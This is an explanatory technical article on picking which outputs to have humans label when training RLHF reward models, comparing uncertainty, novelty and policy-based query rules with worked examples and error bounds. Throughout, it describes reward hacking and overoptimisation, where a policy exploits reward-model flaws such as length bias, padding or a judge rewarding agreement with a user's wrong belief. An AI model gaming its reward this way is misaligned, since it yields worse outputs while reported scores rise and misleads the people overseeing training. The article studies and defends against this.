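# Choosing which behaviour to label when training a reward model: uncertainty, novelty or the policy's own behaviour

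## How reward models are trained and why a changing policy exposes their errors

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on tasks where people can judge performance but cannot easily write a formula for it. People compare two examples of the system's behaviour and say which is better. A neural network called the reward model learns to predict these judgements by giving each behaviour a score, and the system then learns to behave in ways that score highly. Researchers call the system being trained the policy and treat it as a probability distribution over its possible behaviours. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) scaled the method up to deep networks, on simulated robots and Atari games, and RLHF has since become a standard stage in training chatbots.

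Human labels are scarce. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a summariser on 2 million attempts but had human judgments on only about 60,000 samples, so the reward model had to score the rest. Researchers have to choose which behaviours the labelled samples should cover, which is hard because the policy's behaviour keeps changing during training.

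### From comparisons to a score

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI trained a policy to summarise Reddit posts. For each post, they collected candidate summaries from the current policy, the policy they had started from, the post's own author and various baselines. A hired labeller saw two candidates, together called a query, and picked the better one. The team fitted a reward model to the accumulated answers and trained the policy using its scores as the reward. They could then repeat the process with samples from the new policy.

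The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If the reward model gives summary A the score r(A) and summary B the score r(B), the predicted chance that a labeller picks A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1 and the formula gives a 73% chance that A is preferred. Chess ratings work the same way, with the gap between two players' Elo points giving the chance that one beats the other. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the predictions, because only the gaps matter. For robots, where a query is a pair of short clips, r is the sum of the rewards over each clip.

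Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which for one query is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeller's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller picks A and 1.31 if the labeller picks B. In the second case, training adjusts the network's weights to bring the two scores closer together or reverse their order.

Labellers do not always agree, even with good instructions. On a subset of the summary comparisons, labellers matched the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers matched one another 73% of the time. To allow for mistakes, the 2017 experiments used a model in which the person has a 10% chance of answering at random. Noise in the answers creates aleatoric uncertainty, which more labels will not remove. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, so more labels do reduce it. A reward model's prediction alone does not show which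 kind is present. A predicted 50% may mean that two summaries are equally good, or that the training data contained nothing like either of them. Another label is more likely to help in the second case.

### How optimisation multiplies a rare error

The policy does not simply chase the score. Developers usually subtract a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from the starting policy. It is named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which averages, over the policy's own outputs, the logarithm of how much likelier each output has become. With τ as the weight on the penalty, the policy maximises

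average reward − τ × KL(policy, starting policy)

Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and to keep its outputs close to those the reward model was trained on.

This objective has an exact solution. Writing π₀ for the starting policy, x for the prompt, y for the response and β for 1/τ, the best policy is

π(y given x) = π₀(y given x) × exp(β × r(x, y)) / Z(x)

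where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, substitute this policy back in. The objective becomes τ × log Z(x) minus τ times the divergence between the policy in training and the one in the formula, and that is largest when the two coincide. (Many papers use β for the penalty weight itself, the inverse of β here.) Real training only approximates the formula, which goes by the name of exponential tilt, but it shows plainly what the pressure does. Each output keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score.

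Suppose the summariser pads one summary in a hundred with needless words. Padded summaries are worse, but the reward model scores them 2 points above the rest. At β = 1, the tilt raises their share from 1% to about 7%. At β = 3, with the same reward model error but more pressure, it raises their share to about 80%.

An ordinary accuracy check would barely have revealed this error. If both summaries in each test pair come from the starting policy, only about 2% of pairs compare a padded summary with an ordinary one, so getting all of them wrong lowers the reward model's accuracy by about 2 percentage points.

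In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) computed an example of this with a real language model. The model answered trivia questions after the user had stated a wrong belief, and chose the wrong answer 3.1% of the time. A second model, instructed to reward agreement with the user, acted as judge. Tilting the first model towards the judge's scores at β = 4 raised the error rate to 37.7%. The researchers built the flaw into the judge on purpose and restricted each question to two possible answers, so the figure illustrates the mechanism but doesn't measure how often such flaws arise on their own.

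### Drift, reward hacking and overoptimisation

For a summariser, the policy's outputs are single texts, and their probabilities are all one needs. A robot or a game-player passes through many states, so one has to count how often it reaches each of them. That count is the visitation distribution, also called the occupancy measure. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define it for a state s and action a as

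μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) × expected sum over times t of γᵗ × [1 if the agent is in s and takes a at time t, otherwise 0]

where γ, slightly below 1, discounts the distant future. The policy's return, meaning its total discounted reward on the same scale, is then the sum of μ(s, a) × R(s, a) over all states and actions. It follows that the error in a policy's predicted return is the reward model's error at each point, weighted by how often the policy goes there. A large mistake about a place the policy never visits costs nothing, until training takes the policy there.

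Policy drift is the change in the visitation distribution during training. Ziegler and colleagues warned in 2019 that a reward model trained on the starting policy's samples would face a large distributional shift if the trained policy ended up very different. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) gives the same explanation for the failures of reward models trained on fixed data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep-learning theory, uses the term "reward-model generalisation gap" for the resulting difference between how well the model predicts preferences on its training data and on the optimised policy's outputs.

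Real reward models can favour length, much as in the padding example. Stiennon and colleagues found a modest bias of this kind when they had labellers make small edits that improved summaries. When the edit also made the summary shorter, human evaluators preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) show more clearly how optimisation can exploit a bias towards length. They trained models on three sets of preference data. On WebGPT, a set of long-form questions and answers, average length rose from 100 to 230 tokens (word fragments), and only 2% of the reward gain remained when they compared outputs of similar length. The remaining gain was 27% on a dialogue set and 53% on technical questions, where the figure was probably higher because the starting answers were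 already near the length limit.

Longer answers can be better answers, so growth in length does not prove reward hacking. Reward hacking occurs when the policy gains predicted reward through behaviour that is worse, or no better, by the true reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. It calls a proxy reward unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward, and proves that across all possible stochastic policies this holds only in trivial cases, such as a constant reward. Practically any imperfect reward model can therefore be hacked, and what matters is whether training leads the policy to behaviour that does so. Laidlaw and colleagues define hacking by its outcome. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the starting policy's behaviour, and hacking has occurred if optimising the proxy produces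 a policy with lower true reward than the starting policy.

Overoptimisation is the stage of training at which predicted reward still rises while true reward falls. In the summariser's case, labellers liked its summaries more under light optimisation but less under heavier optimisation, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect by using a large reward model in place of the human, whose scores later work calls gold reward. In their experiments, the KL penalty acted like early stopping. It made the policy stop changing sooner but did not increase the gold reward earned at a given KL distance from the initial policy, though they cautioned that this result might depend on their training settings.

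### Where a fixed number of labels should go

Collecting more labels improves the policy only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the attainable gain in true reward grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, provided the policy's permitted distance from its starting point also grows with that logarithm. By that formula, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the gain by about 12%. Their theory assumes the pairs are chosen without any knowledge of the rewards or of which responses will matter later, so it leaves open how much better a well-chosen set of queries could do.

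Labelling can broadly target behaviour the reward model is unsure about, behaviour unlike anything labelled or visited before, or the policy's own behaviour. The last option is ambiguous, which causes much of the disagreement in the literature. It can mean current-policy queries, which show the labeller what the policy does now, or optimised-policy queries, which come from a policy already trained against the present reward model and show where training will lead.

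In the padding example, the current policy pads 1% of the time, so about 10 of 500 pairs from it contain one padded summary and one ordinary one. For the policy optimised at β = 3, about 160 of 500 pairs do. But if the optimisation pressure is so strong that nearly every summary is padded, most pairs contain two padded summaries, and labellers' answers give little information about whether padding is bad. Drawing candidates from several sources, as the summarisation team did, guards against this.

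Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that overseers should be queried only about the policy's recent behaviour. In their example, a robot is learning to pick up blocks, but its overseer is asked about not harming humans. They argue that the answer may improve the reward model overall but doesn't help the robot learn to grasp a block. The argument is persuasive about learning speed, but the example raises a safety concern, because a developer would want the label about harm before the robot becomes strong enough to cause any.

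The two camps use the term "on-policy" differently. Hu and colleagues mean behaviour close to the policy's latest version, so the queries change as the agent trains. Dandapanthula and colleagues mean samples from the base model before any optimisation, which they reject as too unlikely to contain the rare outputs that the judge overrates. The two positions are compatible. When labelling rounds are frequent and the policy changes little between them, queries from the current policy soon cover the behaviour that further optimisation produces. They never do if a developer labels once and then optimises hard. Frequent rounds cost money, since each one needs new annotations and a new training run.

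### What the studies measure

Experiments on query rules report several different quantities, and it is easy to read a win on one as a win on another.

Reward-model accuracy is the share of pairs that the model ranks in the same order as the true reward, so it depends on the choice of pairs. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, note that during RLHF the model scores only the current policy's outputs, so accuracy on a benchmark of other models' outputs can be misleading. They also proved that training can be very slow even with a perfectly accurate reward model, if it gives nearly equal scores to the outputs the policy is likely to produce. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), benchmark accuracy strongly predicted success when a system draws several responses and keeps the top-scoring one, but in RLHF training it also mattered whether the policy and the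 reward model came from the same model family. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) weighted each misranking by the harm it does to training. This weighted measure usually tracked the final model's performance better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation was still sometimes weak.

Robot-control studies tend to report task return per label, measured with the simulator's true reward. This shows how fast the agent learned, but a poor return can come from reward hacking or from a reward model too vague to learn from.

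Language-model studies often report win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the new model's output to another's. Singhal and colleagues showed that this measure can reveal little. On the WebGPT task, they replaced the learned reward model with a reward based only on length, up to a target. The policy trained this way beat the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the policy trained on the learned reward model. The judges were language models, which may have favoured long answers.

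Only the gap between predicted and true reward measures reward hacking directly. Gao and colleagues treat it as a sign of how far the policy is exploiting the reward model. Measuring the gap requires the true reward, which is expensive to get from human judges, so the gold-reward experiments use a substitute. The gap can also widen while true reward is still rising, so seeing when overoptimisation begins requires the curves for both predicted and true reward. A study that reports only returns or win rates can show that one query rule beat another, but not that it did so by reducing reward hacking.

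## The rules for choosing queries, step by step

Ideally, a developer would ask the question whose answer most improves the final policy. Decision theorists call this improvement the value of information. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, define it for reward models as the improvement in an agent that optimises the updated model. Nobody computes it exactly, because that would mean retraining the reward model and the policy for every possible answer to every candidate query. With 1,000 candidates and two possible answers to each, choosing one query would take 2,000 training runs. All the rules below are substitutes that take less computation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* describes its own rule as a crude approximation and names the value of information as the ideal.

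Most of the rules for robots and games follow the same routine. A replay buffer stores the agent's past behaviour. At each labelling session, a program randomly pairs clips from the buffer, scores each pair, and sends the highest-scoring pairs to the labeller. The usual baseline, uniform sampling, skips the scoring and sends random pairs.

Scoring takes computing time but no human time. *LEMUR* (2026), which presents a method for learning from several teachers at once, tested a rule that scored a pool of candidate queries ten times larger than the batch it needed. The gain over uniform sampling was modest, and how much behaviour each query covered mattered more than which clips it contained.

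### Uncertainty

Uncertainty rules usually need an ensemble, meaning several reward models trained on the same labels from different random starting weights. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for comparing such methods, use three. For a given query, let pᵢ be the probability that model i assigns to the labeller preferring the first clip, and let p̄ be the average over the N models. Two common scores measure how far the models disagree:

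variance = (1/N) × sum over i of (pᵢ − p̄)²

range = highest pᵢ − lowest pᵢ

The 2017 experiments used the variance. Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) prefer the range in *DUO* because it suits small ensembles, whereas other measures may need many models to be accurate.

A third score, entropy, is highest when the prediction is close to 50%:

H(p̄) = −p̄ log₂ p̄ − (1 − p̄) log₂(1 − p̄)

Entropy runs from 0 bits for a certain prediction to 1 bit for a 50/50 one. It takes less compute than disagreement because it works with a single reward model, which is how Lee and colleagues compute it. But it doesn't distinguish a lack of data from noise in the labeller's answers, so it keeps selecting pairs that really are equally good. Feng and colleagues add that people find these pairs the hardest to compare, although they acknowledge that entropy and disagreement perform similarly with simulated labellers.

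Information gain removes the noise by subtracting the average entropy of the individual models:

information gain = H(p̄) − (1/N) × sum over i of H(pᵢ)

*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) explains that this is largest when the ensemble as a whole is uncertain but each model is confident. Three models that all predict 50% give 1 − 1 = 0 bits. Three models that predict 10%, 40% and 90% give about 0.36 bits, because they disagree and a label would help show which is right.

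An ensemble of three models takes three times as much compute to train and run as one model. This hardly matters for the small networks in robot experiments, but Hu and colleagues point out that it can be prohibitive when the reward model is a large language model.

### Novelty and diversity

Novelty rules ignore what the reward model predicts. They turn each query into a list of numbers, x, and measure how far it lies from the queries that already have labels:

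novelty = smallest distance from x to any labelled query

The results depend heavily on the choice of x. Lee and colleagues join the states from both clips into one long list and take the straight-line distance between lists. They note as a flaw that swapping the two clips changes the list even though the question is the same. Reddy and colleagues compress each state with a neural network, then average the distance over all the labelled trajectories instead of using only the nearest one.

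A labelling session normally needs a batch of queries, and the 100 most novel ones may be near-copies of each other. Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, treat the choice of a batch as a covering problem, known as k-centre. The aim is to pick the batch that makes this quantity as small as possible:

the largest distance from any candidate to its nearest labelled or newly chosen query

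A greedy procedure gives an approximate answer. It finds the candidate farthest from everything labelled, adds it to the batch, treats it as labelled, and repeats until the batch is full. The number of distances to compute grows with the pool size times the batch size, and Lee and colleagues found that this slowed query selection.

Sener and Savarese also proved a bound on the gap between a classifier's average error on its labelled images and its average error on the whole pool. An extra label tightens the bound only if it shrinks that largest distance. The proof assumes that the classifier fits its labelled data perfectly and that similar images have similar errors. The bound applies to the average over a fixed pool, so it guarantees nothing about behaviour that a policy discovers later.

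Clustering is the other common way to spread out a batch. A program groups similar candidates and picks the one nearest the centre of each group. This selects more typical examples than k-centre, which favours outliers. *Improving greedy core-set configurations for active learning with uncertainty-scaled distances* (2022) shows that the two methods produce different covering distances, so clustering can't replace k-centre when the aim is to leave no candidate far from a labelled one.

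Diversity also combines well with uncertainty. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) starts with a shortlist of informative queries and narrows it down. In one version, successive elimination, the program compares two similar queries, discards the less informative one, and repeats this until the batch is the right size. *APReL* (2021), a software library that includes these methods, describes successive elimination as often the most data-efficient of the simple methods.

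Finding the most spread-out batch exactly is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for every large case. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) therefore recommends a determinantal point process, a probability distribution that gives more weight to batches whose queries are informative and different from one another.

Clips that look different can still give the reward model the same information, since a robot can fall over in many ways. Feng and colleagues therefore cluster queries by the difference in predicted reward between the two clips at each moment, not by the robot's physical states. The drawback is that the measure of diversity then depends on the reward model. If the model wrongly scores a strange clip as ordinary, the clip will be grouped with ordinary ones.

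None of these methods can select behaviour that is missing from the pool, so some researchers produce variety earlier, when the agent acts. *PB²* (2025) fills the pool with recent behaviour from a population of deliberately different policies. *EnQuery* (de Heuvel, Seiler and Bennewitz, 2024) trains four robot-navigation policies with a penalty for choosing similar actions, so that a person can compare several routes between the same two points. However, above a certain penalty weight, the robots' success at reaching the goal dropped quickly.

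### Sampling from the current policy

The most direct policy-based rule is to run the current policy and ask for labels on the results. This is easy for a chatbot, which only has to generate two responses to the same prompt. A robot has to spend extra time in the environment, which matters if it would otherwise learn from stored experience.

Hu and colleagues avoid the extra runs by drawing queries only from the most recent trajectories in the replay buffer, usually the last ten. This takes a few lines of code. It assumes that recent behaviour resembles current behaviour, which is reasonable unless the policy has just changed sharply.

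Older trajectories can also be relevant, if the current policy would still act the same way. Feng and colleagues score each stored trajectory by the likelihood of its actions under the current policy π:

O = sum over times t of log π(aₜ given sₜ)

They subtract the buffer's average score from each trajectory's score, divide by the standard deviation, and set negative results to zero. They then sample trajectories in proportion to the results, so a trajectory with a below-average score is never selected. The formula leaves out how likely the environment's responses were, because that is unknown. A trajectory containing a freak accident can therefore count as typical if the agent's actions were typical.

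A developer can also multiply an uncertainty score by how often the current policy produces the behaviour, which favours behaviour that is both common and poorly understood. Feng and colleagues get a similar effect in stages, selecting first for likelihood, then for uncertainty, then for diversity.

### Sampling from an optimised policy

Optimised-policy sampling adds a trial training run. The developer freezes the reward model and trains a copy of the policy against it, ideally as hard as in the planned final run. Labellers then compare the copy's outputs, and the developer uses their comparisons to update the reward model before training the real policy. As the pressure β rises, the exponential tilt makes overrated responses more common in the copy's output, so labellers are more likely to see them.

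The main cost is another training run for each round of labels. A cheaper imitation is to sample many responses and keep those with the highest predicted reward. Reddy and colleagues skip the policy altogether and search for a trajectory τ that maximises

predicted reward of τ + λ × log p(τ)

where p(τ) is a learned estimate of how realistic the trajectory is. They then ask a simulated user to label each step, instead of comparing two clips. If λ is too low, the search can produce scenes that a person couldn't interpret. If it is too high, the search stays close to ordinary behaviour. The method also needs a model of the environment, which is hard to learn for complex visual scenes.

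*UBP2* (2026) partly achieves this without a rehearsal, by ranking all stored pairs on a mixture of predicted preference and uncertainty. Dandapanthula and colleagues propose envelope sampling, which starts from the optimised policy and shifts some probability towards its rarer outputs.

### Five queries that separate the rules

Suppose a developer has five candidate queries and can label only one. For each query, three reward models have each predicted the chance that the labeller will prefer the first clip. Current visitation is the share of the policy's behaviour that resembles the first clip.

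| Query | Three predictions | Variance | Range | Entropy of mean (bits) | Current visitation | Variance × visitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10, 0.40, 0.90 | 0.1089 | 0.80 | 0.997 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| B | 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 | 0.0017 | 0.10 | 1.000 | 0.20 | 0.0003 |
| C | 0.95, 0.96, 0.97 | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.242 | 0.01 | under 0.0001 |
| D | 0.50, 0.70, 0.90 | 0.0267 | 0.40 | 0.881 | 0.30 | 0.0080 |
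| E | 0.55, 0.60, 0.65 | 0.0017 | 0.10 | 0.971 | 0 | 0 |

E lies farthest from all past labels. For C, the models rank the first clip above the second, but the labeller would prefer the second. Training against the current reward model will make the first clip's behaviour 60% of what the policy does.

Variance and range both select A, where the models disagree most. Entropy selects B, narrowly ahead of A, although the models agree that B is close to a tie. Information gain avoids that mistake, giving A 0.36 bits and B about 0.005 bits. Novelty selects E. Sampling from the current policy is most likely to produce D, which also scores highest when variance is multiplied by visitation.

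Only optimised-policy sampling is likely to produce C, the one query that would expose the coming reward hack. The winning clip's jump from 1% to about 60% does not require extreme optimisation pressure. A predicted preference of 96% corresponds to a gap of about 3.2 points between the two clips. If everything else the policy does scores about the same as the losing clip, a tilt with β = 1.6 is enough to produce that jump.

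A bigger labelling budget would not help the uncertainty rules here, because C ranks last on all three scores. Feng and colleagues would remove C before scoring, because they drop any query on which all the models favour the same clip.

These numbers were invented to make the rules disagree, and small changes to them can change which behaviour a rule selects. Suppose one of the three models had detected the flaw and predicted 0.05 for C instead of 0.95. The variance would rise to about 0.19 and the range to 0.92, so both disagreement rules would select C. Variance times visitation would still select D, because the policy currently shows C's behaviour only 1% of the time. Novelty would select the hack if it looked unlike anything labelled before, such as a robot moving in a bizarre way. It would probably miss a summariser that adds a few needless words to otherwise normal text.

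### How each rule fails

Disagreement fails when all the models make the same mistake. This is common because they usually have the same architecture and learn from the same labels. In the 2017 experiments, each model trained on a different random resample of the comparisons, which adds some variety but can't supply a comparison that nobody made. If longer summaries won every labelled comparison, all the models may learn that length is good. Their agreement then shows only that they learned the same thing from the labels.

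Choosing queries by novelty has the opposite problem, because it picks out differences that don't matter. In a car-racing game, Reddy and colleagues found that the most novel clips showed the car standing still, because most of the training data showed it moving. With handwritten digits, the novelty queries were grainy images that clustered around a few digits. They helped at first, when the reward model had learned little, but made learning less efficient later on. An unusual clip is worth labelling if training might lead the policy to similar situations, but a distance measure doesn't capture how likely that is.

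Current-policy sampling keeps the labels close to what the policy already does. In the example, 100 random draws would contain C's behaviour once on average, and 37% of such sessions would miss it. Even a session that includes it may get only one answer about it, and that answer may be wrong. This sampling also misses good behaviour that the policy hasn't discovered yet. Frequent labelling rounds would pick up C as its share grows, but only after the policy has started to exploit the error.

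Optimised-policy sampling finds behaviour that the reward model overrates but misses behaviour that it underrates. If the model scores a good response too low, the trained copy stops producing it, so no label corrects the mistake. Reddy and colleagues partly cover this gap by also requesting labels for trajectories with the lowest predicted reward, though their main purpose was to collect examples of unsafe states.

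The result also depends on how hard the developer trains the copy. At β = 0.5, C's behaviour would make up only about 5% of the copy's output, so a rehearsal with light training could miss a hack that dominates the final run. One rehearsal is not always enough, because correcting C may shift the policy to the next behaviour that the reward model overrates.

### Exploration bonuses and uncertainty penalties

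Researchers also use ensemble disagreement to change the reward itself, and it is easy to confuse this with choosing queries. Let r̄ be the average reward that the ensemble predicts for an action, and σ the standard deviation of those predictions. The policy then trains on

r̄ + c × σ

σ is an exploration bonus when c is positive, rewarding the agent for going where the reward models disagree, and a penalty for going there when c is negative. A query rule only determines what the labeller sees and doesn't change the reward.

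Liang, Shu and colleagues tested the bonus on simulated robot arms in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They shrank c steadily during training, so the agent explored early and later focused on predicted reward. On a task of sweeping an object into a hole, with 10,000 queries, the average success rate rose from 80% to 100% with the bonus. On unlocking a door, with 5,000 queries, it rose from 66% to 80%, but results varied so much across five runs that this difference is weak evidence of a benefit. The bonus affected labelling indirectly, by filling the buffer with more behaviour that the reward model was uncertain about. It also rewards the agent for visiting states where the reward model is unreliable, which makes sense only while new labels are still correcting the model.

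The distinction is less clear for language models, because a sampled response can go straight to the labeller. An exploration bonus then changes both what the policy does and what people judge. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) uses such a bonus. Each query compares a response from the current policy with one from a second policy, which the method updates at intervals.

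Penalties need no new labels, so a developer can apply them after labelling has ended, as several experiments on overoptimisation do. Like disagreement-based queries, they do little about errors on which the models agree. In the example, converting the predictions back into score gaps gives a standard deviation of about 1.8 points for A and 0.2 for C. With c = −1, the penalty would take 1.8 points from behaviour the policy almost never shows, but would cut the lead of C's overrated clip only from 3.2 points to 3.0.

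## What theory says about where reward errors do harm

As training moves the policy away from the behaviour that people labelled, the reward model's average error changes. Theory can give an upper bound on how much the error grows, and the bound shows which labels would help most.

### Carrying an error from one policy to another

Let ρ be the distribution that the labelled outputs came from, π a later policy, and e(y) the error on output y, meaning its predicted reward minus its true reward. Multiplying and dividing by ρ(y) changes nothing:

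sum over y of π(y) × e(y)² = sum over y of (π(y) / ρ(y)) × ρ(y) × e(y)²

The fraction π(y)/ρ(y) is the density ratio. It gives how many times more often the later policy produces y than the labelled distribution did. Putting the largest ratio in place of all the others can only raise the sum, so

mean squared error under π ≤ largest density ratio × mean squared error under ρ

Statisticians call this step a change of measure. For robots, the same step uses visitation distributions. If π produces something that ρ never produces, the ratio is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

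Suppose a policy produces a particular output once in 1,000 attempts. The output's true reward is 0, but the reward model scores it 5. The model correctly scores every other output 0. The mean squared error on the starting policy is 0.001 × 25 = 0.025, which looks excellent. But at β = 2, the exponential tilt multiplies the odds of the overrated output by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the trained policy produces it about 96% of the time. Its density ratio is 957. The bound on the mean squared error under the trained policy is therefore 957 × 0.025 = 23.9, which matches the actual error.

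The bound is exact here because all of the error is on the output whose probability grew most. Optimisation tends to produce this worst case because it raises the probability of outputs whose reward is overestimated. The policy's predicted reward rises to 4.8 while its true reward stays at 0. If the output's true reward had been −1, the starting error would still have been only 0.036, but the policy's true reward would have fallen to about −0.96.

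Developers care less about the error itself than about regret, the gap between the trained policy and the best one. Because the trained policy maximises the predicted objective, its regret is at most the sum of two quantities:

- how much the model overrates what the trained policy does
- how much the model underrates what the best policy would do

Labels drawn only from the trained policy deal with the first but not the second. In the example all outputs are equally good, so the best policy is the starting one. Ordinary outputs make up 99.9% of the starting policy's outputs but only 4% of the trained policy's, a density ratio of 23. If half the labels came from each policy, neither ratio could exceed 2, because the mixture would give every output at least half the probability that either policy gives it. This is another reason to draw candidates from several sources, although in practice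 nobody can sample from the best policy.

Dandapanthula and colleagues proved a version that handles both quantities at once:

regret ≤ (β / 2) × largest density ratio × variance of the error under ρ

The bound now uses the largest ratio over a whole path of policies, from the one trained on the reward model to the one that training on the true reward would give. It uses variance because only the gaps between scores matter. In the example the bound is again 23.9, while the actual regret is 3.2, all of it from the KL penalty, so the bound holds but is about seven times the actual regret. Their envelope sampling is based on the same inequality and chooses the distribution to label so that the largest ratio is as small as possible.

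### The argument for labelling current behaviour

The case for current-policy queries starts from the formula that policy-gradient training uses to improve a policy. For single outputs, the gradient of the average predicted reward r̂ is

average over y drawn from π of r̂(y) × ∇ log π(y)

This follows because the gradient of π(y) equals π(y) × ∇ log π(y). The reward model's error affects the update only through the average of e(y) × ∇ log π(y) over the current policy's outputs, so an error on an output the policy never produces has no effect on that update. In tasks with many steps, the sum of later rewards replaces r̂(y), but the agent still collects all those rewards in states it visits.

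The argument is sound for one update, but each update changes which errors matter. The overrated output shows how fast this can happen:

| Pressure reached (β) | Share of the policy's output | Chance that 100 samples include it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 1.2% | 70% |
| 1 | 13% | over 99% |
| 1.5 | 64% | over 99% |
| 2 | 96% | over 99% |

At β = 1, a round of 100 labels would include the output about 13 times, while most of the policy's behaviour is still ordinary. The output's share grows fastest in the middle of training, so labelling rounds that seemed frequent enough early on may later be too far apart.

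Hu and colleagues support their version of the rule with an error bound. If the reward model's average absolute error on the current policy's visits is at most ε, and the agent's value estimates add a further error of at most α, then the total error in the estimated values is at most

ε / (1 − γ) + α

With a discount γ of 0.99, a reward error of 0.01 could become a value error of 1. The proof assumes that the distribution of states stays the same after one more step, which holds only once the policy's state frequencies have settled. The bound also covers only how well the agent evaluates its current policy, so it doesn't show that the next policy will be better.

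Their agents don't follow the policy gradient exactly, either. Half of each training batch comes from the whole replay buffer, so reward errors on old states affect the updates. For agents like these, the claim that errors elsewhere don't matter is only approximately true.

### When a low error guarantees a good policy

In the 2024 paper *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues studied when a reward model's low error on the training distribution ensures low regret. They call a distribution safe, for given limits on error and regret, if every reward model within the error limit leads to a policy within the regret limit. This is a worst-case standard, so a single reward model that meets the error limit but leads to a policy that exceeds the regret limit makes the distribution unsafe.

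Their positive result is that any distribution giving some probability to every state and action becomes safe once the error is small enough. A single-step case shows why. Suppose the policy always picks the output with the highest score. Its regret is at most the size of the error on its pick plus the size of the error on the truly best output. If the average absolute error is ε, those two errors can add up to no more than

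ε / (smallest probability of any output under ρ)

In the running example this is 0.005 / 0.001 = 5, so the guarantee permits exactly the error that caused the trouble. The guarantee is far weaker for language models, because a reply of 20 tokens, each with probability one in ten, has probability 10⁻²⁰, and no realistic training error is small compared with that.

The negative results show that a reward model with low error can still make a bad policy optimal. Suppose a bad policy visits only states and actions that together make up less than ε of the labelled data. A reward model could give them all the top reward, be right everywhere else, and still have an error below ε on a scale where rewards run from 0 to 1. Fluri, Lang and colleagues add that if 1,000 bad policies share no states and actions, any labelled distribution must put 0.1% or less of its probability on the states and actions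 that at least one of them visits. No fixed distribution can cover them all well, so the reward model has to be more accurate or the labels have to follow the policy.

They found that similar problems persist under regularisation, including the KL penalty. In RLHF, even samples from the starting policy can form an unsafe distribution if that policy produces some bad response rarely enough. For example, under the exponential tilt with β = 2, an output with a starting frequency of one in 1,000 needs a score of about 3.5 to make up half of the policy's outputs, which gives an average absolute error of 0.0035. An output with a frequency of one in a million needs a score of only 6.9, which gives an average error of 0.0000069. The required score grows so slowly as outputs become rarer that the average error shrinks towards zero.

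Limiting the range of scores breaks this pattern. If scores must lie between 0 and 5, the density ratio can't exceed e¹⁰ at β = 2, and the one-in-a-million output makes up only about 2% of the policy's outputs. So a KL penalty protects against very rare errors if the reward model's range is limited, but it doesn't protect against the one-in-a-thousand error.

The type of penalty matters as well. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend replacing KL with the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which averages the squared distance of the density ratio from 1, and measuring it between visitation distributions. Their guarantee, restated in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), uses the correlation r between proxy and true reward on the base policy's behaviour. If σ is the standard deviation of the proxy there, the penalty is

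σ × √(1 − r²) × √χ²

Whenever the gain in predicted reward exceeds this penalty, true reward must have improved. The weight on √χ² is 0.44σ at a correlation of 0.9 and 0.14σ at 0.99, so a better reward model permits more optimisation. In the running example, the weight for an uninformative proxy (r = 0) gives a penalty of 4.78 points, exactly cancelling the predicted gain. The KL penalty for the same policy is only 3.2 points, so hacking still yields a net gain. However, a developer has to know r to set the weight on √χ², and estimating r requires true-reward labels.

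### How much the labelled data must cover

Density ratios also explain a difference between two ways of using the same comparisons. Offline contrastive methods train the policy directly on a fixed set of pairs, without a reward model. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which treats τ × log(π(y)/π₀(y)) as the reward of output y. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) compared such methods with the usual two-stage procedure, where a reward model scores fresh samples from the policy.

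They proved that DPO needs global coverage, meaning that for every possible policy, including very bad ones, the density ratio to the starting policy must stay below some constant C. Their counterexample has three responses, and the starting policy produces only the first two. A DPO policy can fit the rewards of those two almost perfectly while giving each slightly too little probability. The missing probability goes to the third response, which appears in no comparison, so nothing in the training data lowers that probability. Since the starting policy never produces the third response, the KL divergence is infinite and the objective falls to minus infinity. Real language models give every text some tiny probability, so their divergence would be very large instead of infinite.

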